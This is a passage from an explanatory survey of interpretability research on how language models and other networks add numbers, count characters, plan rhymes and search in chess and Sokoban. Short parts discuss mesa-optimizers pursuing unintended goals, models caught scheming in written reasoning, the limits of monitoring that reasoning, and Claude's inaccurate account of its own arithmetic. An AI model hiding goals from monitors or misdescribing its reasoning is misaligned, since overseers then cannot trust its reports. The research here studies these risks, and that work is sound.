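| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the answer |
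|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so a noisy network can read the last digit from it much more reliably.

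Kantamneni and Tegmark found good evidence that GPT-J uses the waves. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. The model's own vector raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine leading principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect.

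The evidence for the clock rule is weaker. At the last token, a helix for a + b fits the activations well. MLP layers 14 to 18 seem to build it from the helices for a and b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the "pizza" networks show that the same circles can be combined in more than one way. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

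### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models, and concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than by following a single algorithm. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late MLP layers were enough to compute the answers for each operation. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of inputs and found that one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, while others respond when, for instance, the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it or provides information to later layers, and the right answer usually gets the highest score.

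An automatic procedure assigned 91% of these neurons to a type of rule, but it used a fairly lenient threshold, counting a match if more than 60% of the relevant inputs overlapped. The researchers had also chosen the types by looking at the neurons. Switching off the neurons of one type gave better evidence. It lowered accuracy on the prompts that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. When the model answered wrongly, the rules added slightly less to the right answer. These prompts matched more rule neurons than the prompts it got right, so the mistakes were not due to a lack of rules.

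The heuristics also don't seem to replace an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics found in the final model appeared gradually during training, and at every checkpoint examined, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could only study checkpoints where the model was already good at arithmetic, so it could have used another method earlier and dropped it.

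### Rough size and last digit in parallel

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together determine the answer.

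When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The two paths are largely separate, but we can't predict the result of an intervention just by substituting digits.

The pairing of 6 with 9 is a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason to need one. Suppose the input to a feature is a sum of one term that depends on the first number, one that depends on the second, and a constant. Then

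input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network first needs features for narrower sets of pairs, and a later layer can combine these into a feature for the sum.

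When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel paths, so the model's explanation was wrong. A model that writes out its steps may use carries, since it can read back what it wrote. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds explicit carrying in written reasoning about four-digit and six-digit sums. The circuits described here produce an answer in a single pass, and a study of reasoning models would also have to explain how the network uses the written carry.

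### How far the three accounts conflict

One neuron can fit all three descriptions. Suppose its input is proportional to cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10). In the helix account, the neuron responds to a wave with period 10. In the heuristic account, it implements a rule that applies when the sum ends in 5. In an attribution graph, it would belong to the last-digit path. Similarly, a neuron that responds to a wave with period 100 gives the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly compatible with the other two accounts, though they describe a graph of heuristics that build on one another, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered bag.

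However, some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which simple waves don't describe. The helix also did worse than the leading principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so number vectors must also contain something else. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less influence than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama's MLP layers multiply two signals together.

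The dispute about whether this is an algorithm is harder to settle by experiment, because a clock with noisy angles makes mistakes and a large enough set of rules can be right every time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem for comparisons of quantities. Its methods can't rule out that a model also computes the exact answer alongside the heuristics. A test on much longer numbers might distinguish the two, but such numbers don't fit into single tokens, and the model may use a different method for them.

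### Months that go through ordinary addition

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round the circle of months, even though small networks do modular addition on circles.

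To show this, they searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that hold the month, the number to add and the answer. When they copied the relevant subspace from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. It sometimes output 114 instead, perhaps because questions about months never require it to represent the hundreds digit. The transfer worked more than 60% of the time, counting those cases. Questions whose answer is September produced 9 or 21 depending on the sum, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

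A circle of months was present at the token "August" in every layer. At the last token, where the addition happens, probes couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. The model got many questions wrong at the conversion step. When it answered a months question incorrectly, the transferred activations still gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

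Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. The model uses the same 28 for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. They form clusters that each compute the sum for waves of one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This partly reconciles the first two accounts of addition, because a few neurons with recognisable input patterns write to the waves that make up the helix. However, setting those waves to a chosen value reliably changed the answers only when the researchers made the waves ten times stronger than normal. Later layers probably use other information about the sum too.

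Haiku also uses its addition features outside arithmetic, so a study restricted to prompts like "36 + 59 =" would miss some of their uses. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 is from 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6.

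### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51. The model receives text only as tokens, so it has to track how many characters each one contains, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

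After the first layer, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, along which a little noise would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

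Such a curve is called a representation manifold. Ten sparse features also describe it. Each is active over its own range of counts, and about two are active at a time. Interpolating between these features reconstructs the whole curve quite closely.

The curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. In a simplified version, the current count c is at an angle of 2c degrees on a circle, and the line width w is at 2w degrees on a matching circle. If an attention head turns the first point by 10 degrees, the dot product of the two vectors is cos((2(w − c) − 10)°), which is largest when five characters remain. Heads with other rotations respond most strongly at other distances, and together the heads give a good estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary can separate words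 that fit from words that don't.

Interventions support the account. Removing the main directions of the curve made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the counting by interfering with particular attention heads.

The researchers first tried probes and patching without an attribution graph, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometry gave a simpler description only after the graph had helped them find the right variables. This worked because a character count is easy to define and measure, unlike most concepts in text.

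### Why text produces circles and curves

The circle of months is present even where Llama doesn't use it to add, so the need to do modular arithmetic is a poor explanation for it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words appear together. They start from simple word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these frequencies alone. The dot product of two word vectors approximates

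M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other and P_i is how often word i occurs at all. The value is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance.

Suppose that M depends only on how far apart two words are in the year. For the four seasons, let it be 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. These values determine the vectors up to a rotation. After we subtract their average, the coordinates are:

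| Season | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.84 | −0.22 |

The first two directions put the seasons on a circle in the right order. The third is a faster wave, which changes sign from one season to the next. With twelve months there are more of these waves. If the association between words falls exponentially with distance, the wave with frequency k has an amplitude of

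√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where σ sets how quickly the association falls. Slow waves are therefore the largest, which is why a plot of the two main directions shows a circle and further directions add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover a year or a location from curved representations, since a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line.

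The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues then removed all statistics on how often two months occur together. The months still formed a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season and occur near some months more than others. The circle thus comes from a variable that affects much of the vocabulary.

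Modell and colleagues had proposed a related theory in 2025, in which the similarity between two representations encodes the distance between them along the curve. In both theories, a continuous variable is naturally represented as a curve, rather than as a single direction as in the simplest linear account.

The proofs of Karkada and colleagues cover word embeddings, and the match with transformers is an empirical finding. The proofs don't explain how context changes the geometry. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory also doesn't directly cover the character count, which is a quantity the model computes rather than a set of words with their own frequencies. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples in the character count's geometry to a trade-off between using few dimensions and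 keeping the counts distinct, so similar shapes may have different causes.

### Recurring motifs and selected cases

Much of what these studies found combines copying and lookup. Attention heads bring information to the position where the model needs it, and MLP layers then look up what is associated with it: a last digit for 6 and 9, Austin for Texas, February for 14. Parallel paths are also common. When the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one path from the words "plays" and "sport" promotes sports in general, and another from the name promotes basketball. Suppressing either path greatly changed the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. Removing one part may change little even if the part matters, as with several induction heads whose effects add up.

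It is harder to say how common these motifs are in language models, because researchers choose which cases to study. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. Nikankin and colleagues looked for circuits only on prompts the model answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching experiments. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that line breaking gave such a clean result because models do it so well. On one unusual prompt, a malware request written with scrambled capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, and the graph didn't show where the refusal came from.

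Researchers have also studied a narrow selection of models. Most of the detailed work on arithmetic used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, though Nikankin and colleagues included one with 70 billion. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open tool for building and testing feature circuits, covers models with up to 14 billion parameters. The strongest current models may use other methods for the same tasks, especially when they can write out intermediate steps.

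Mislabeled features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from examples of text, had labeled a feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list all the inputs for a feature related to refusing a request, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to notice.

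## Search and planning inside trained networks

A traditional chess program generates possible moves, predicts where each one leads, scores the results and plays the move with the best score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training might produce a network that does something similar internally. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is a mesa-objective. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any of the searching that its designer did.

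The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of network should fail differently. Suppose a network earns reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. If the network has stored reactions to familiar corridors, it will probably get lost in a very different maze. If it searches for routes to red objects, and the new maze has blue doors and something else that is red, it could navigate competently to the wrong place, pursuing a goal nobody intended.

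People use "planning" for at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. A network may choose a later word or move before reaching it (early choice). It may represent the steps that lead to that word or move (a plan). Or it may compare several alternatives by their predicted results, as search requires.

### Why training might favour search

One argument for expecting networks to learn search is that search programs are compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs, it might find the general one even from a single maze. That assumption is the argument's weak point, because the simplicity bias researchers have measured is in networks' outputs, not in the programs that produce them.

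Hubinger and colleagues' other argument is about variety. Let P be the total selection that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search process that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

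(P − f(x))/N + x.

To see the effect, take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of situation | Best value of x | Bits per situation with search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search hardly helps when there are ten kinds of situation and doubles the total when there are 200. But in the model, a rule learned in one situation is useless in all the others, which makes stored rules look worse than they usually are.

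Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Search takes time whenever the network runs, so any pressure toward speed favours working out good rules during training instead. A transformer's fixed number of layers also limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Time is less of an obstacle for a network that can store intermediate results, because it can continue the computation at the next time step.

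### A theorem about world models

Search requires predicting what actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must contain the information for such predictions. The paper defines a world model as a set of approximate probabilities for what happens after each action, whereas the board representation in Othello-GPT records only the current state.

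The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the agent with different goals can then estimate a transition probability p with an error of at most

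√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. It must bet either that the door will open at most k times in the next ten pushes or that it will open more often. The probability of at most two openings is 0.38, and that of at most three is 0.65, so a perfect agent switches bets between k = 2 and k = 3. From this switch, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is near 0.3. With p = 0.3 and n = 101, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as possible.

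Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state. It also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

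The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A huge table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem too. For interpretability, this means that a general agent must contain the information somewhere, but not necessarily in a separate place or a readable form.

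### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a 15-layer transformer that rates every legal move in a single pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine the activations for each square.

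In one of the chess puzzles Jenner and colleagues gave Leela, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, activations at h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

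Across 22,500 puzzles, copying the activations at the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified that destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a randomly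 initialised copy of the network.

So Leela represents part of a future line and uses it to choose a move. This goes beyond early choice, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network failed, so look-ahead may matter less in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. The paper also gives some evidence that the network considers several lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network. If so, a network could find a good line internally and still play a different move.

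### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of its rules. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

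The researchers trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

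To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and direct the first step onto the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors.

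In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the algorithm from the weights of another network with the same design. They found the plan in individual channels, which are grids of activations with one value for each square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value means a box on that square will go right.

The network builds a route in stages. Some weights activate squares next to the boxes and targets, and others extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers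 set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Clearing the stored values of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing 37 random path channels cut it by 41.3%, while clearing the other 37 channels in the network cut it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the extension weights 1.4 times larger, which let the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the main mechanisms in four more training runs, but couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels in the main network.

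This is the best evidence here that a network compares alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, but whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective. The values in the channels work partly like scores, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't record path length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network tends to choose short paths because the search connects those to the target first, not because it scores length separately.

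### Planning a rhyme

A language model writing a couplet could choose the rhyme at the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write toward it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed both features there and injected one for "green", the ending changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

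In a further test on 25 poems, injecting a word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. However, Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. These results show that the model chose a word early, and it also wrote a line that led up to the injected word. Having two candidate words active at once suggests that the model compares them, but doesn't show that it compares the lines they would lead to.

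Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and also changes the words before it so that they fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold corrected many mistakes, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

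Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used a new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers then removed the last word of each second line and had the steered model complete it. The model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the line written under steering, so it had chosen a rhyme sound early without fitting the rest of the line to it. Some features did produce short phrases that lead up to a word, such as "in the night", and did so more often in larger models.

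Jacopin found no sign of a plan for the rhyme at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin chose the features used for the injection by the words they directly promote, so this test could have missed a plan stored in another form. To avoid this problem, Jacopin then copied all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

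*Where's the Plan?* (2026) fits this pattern. In three model families, rhyme information at the line break became easier to decode as models grew, but only some models used it there. Scale seems to help, though it isn't the only factor. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may reward planning more. The strongest current models are much larger than the ones in these studies and are trained with reinforcement learning, so they may plan further ahead.

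### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer might also search for a good model of its input. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that training can produce a network whose layers do gradient descent on examples in the prompt, without changing the network's weights.

For a linear task, one attention layer without the softmax is enough. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the temporary model is y = **w** · **x**, starting from **w** = 0. One gradient step of size η on half the squared error gives **w** = η Σ yᵢ**x**ᵢ, so the prediction for a new input **x** is

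η Σ yᵢ (**x**ᵢ · **x**).

An attention head can compute the prediction that a linear model y = wx would make after one step of gradient descent from w = 0. It compares the new input with each earlier input xᵢ and adds up the outputs yᵢ in proportion to the match. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. A second step raises w to 1.5, closer to the true value of 2.

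Von Oswald and colleagues report that trained linear-attention networks use this construction, but expect it to explain only part of what full transformers do. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training finds one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it doesn't find plain gradient descent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports disagreement about which algorithm transformers learn, even for linear regression.

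This is optimization in a narrow sense. The network reduces the error of a temporary model, but it doesn't represent future actions or choose among their consequences. Finding this kind of optimization in a language model would give us little evidence about whether that model pursues goals.

### Redirecting a search

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed "retargeting the search", a use for interpretability that depends on the network having learned to search. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained system and the place where it receives its target, then put a different target there, such as the system's own concept of what its user intends. They wouldn't need to understand the whole network or train it to have the right goal.

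The proposal assumes that the search is general enough to accept many targets, and that the target is separate from the process that searches for it. It also assumes that the network already contains the desired concept in a form the search can use.

The Sokoban results support only part of this. Bush and colleagues could change the agent's route, but it still pushed the same boxes onto targets, so its goal hadn't changed. The network has channels for target locations, and editing them might make the agent push boxes elsewhere. It would still have the same type of goal, because the extension weights encode movement on a grid and couldn't be used for another kind. The preference for short paths would be harder to replace, because no separate part of the network represents it.

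Replacing "rabbit" with "green" in Haiku looks more like retargeting, because the model wrote a new line to suit the new word. But Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for completing couplets, and they expect models to learn planning one common task at a time. If so, researchers would find many small planners with their own kinds of target, and changing one would not affect the others. None of these experiments found a general search process that takes an arbitrary goal as input. Much more capable systems might have one, for the reasons given in the argument about varied environments, but these networks are too small or too specialised for us to tell.

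### Plans in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can write down a plan, read it back and revise it. The text serves as memory, so the model can compare more alternatives than its layers allow in one pass. This weakens the objection that networks are too shallow for search, but the search may be spread over many tokens, so that the activations at any one position don't contain all of it.

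Some planning is visible in a model's written reasoning, without interpretability tools. Hanna and Ameisen mention earlier work that caught models scheming, or working toward hidden goals, by reading their reasoning. They warn that this monitoring could miss plans a model makes in its activations. Written reasoning can also misdescribe the model's computation, as Haiku's account of its own addition did, so researchers still need to test whether changing a written plan changes what the model does.

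## How far structure repeats from one network to another

Researchers usually learn about structure from networks they can study closely, then apply their findings to networks they can't. Findings from a small open model help with a large commercial one only if the two organise their computation in similar ways. Findings about one version of a model may also not hold for later versions, since developers often keep training a model after release.

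In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and called it speculative. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues explain that if universality mostly holds, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of circuits and use it to identify the parts of each new model. If every model has different circuits, studying any one model in detail by hand makes less sense, and effort would be better spent on automated methods.

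The word covers at least four claims:

| Claim | What matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | which inputs the networks represent as alike | the features behind the likeness |
| Same features | the properties of the input they represent | how they compute and use them |
| Same circuits | the kinds of component and their connections | which particular heads or neurons fill each place |
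| Same algorithm | the steps of the computation | the components that carry out each step |

Evidence that two networks share one kind of structure is often poor evidence that they share another. For example, the clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine them by different methods.

### Which inputs a network treats as alike

Two networks have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so we can't compare their activation vectors directly. Instead, we can compare how each network arranges the same inputs. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each network, then calculates the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common.

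In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to 78 vision models. The models that could do more tasks resembled one another more than the weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

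The best score for a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1. This means that about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models on average, among 1,024 pairs of images and captions, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Longer captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably comes from captions that leave out most of what an image shows.

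Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they learned. Wider layers have more dimensions that can correlate by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best match tends to be higher.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers. If the real score is 0.5 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.4, the calibrated score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.17. They then measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. For linear CKA, a standard measure based on the similarities between all pairs of inputs, the correlation fell from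 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison varies two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, this measure uses the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one tree, and it counts the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size.

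This tree is only partly global, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the total. That may be partly why the tree measure and the neighbour measure ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues also gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the networks. When a 10% difference cut a link's weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value. With a setting ten times stricter, it fell to 6%. These figures would fit an average difference of about 17%, so the strict setting requires a much closer match than one would expect between a model of images and a model of text. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the weighting became stricter, which is more informative than the drop in the score.

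None of these measures identifies what the networks represent. Two networks could both group photographs of cows together, one because of the animals and the other because of the grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection, called the disjunction problem. If a state usually occurs with horses but sometimes with cows in poor light, correlation alone can't show whether it represents "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse, or cow in poor light". Interventions that test how the network uses the state would be better evidence.

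### Neurons and features

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. The shared architecture and training data made this a favourable setting for finding matches. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layers, and averaged the result over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, though they admit the threshold has no principled basis.

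In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons counted as universal, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and reached 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons were easier to interpret than most. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. They tend to have large weights and to be active rarely but strongly, as one would expect of neurons that represent a single feature.

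The models may share many features despite the low percentage. A network in superposition can spread a feature over many neurons, and another network can spread the same feature over a different set, so no single pair of neurons would match. In vision models, where single neurons are often easier to interpret, several studies have found the same kinds of neurons in different networks, including curve detectors.

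Researchers can avoid relying on neurons by matching the entries of learned dictionaries instead, but *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most such comparisons assume that a common set of hidden variables produced all the data and that training recovers them. Dictionary methods also assume that these variables are sparse. A failed match is also hard to interpret, because sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries even from the same network.

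### Circuits whose parts change

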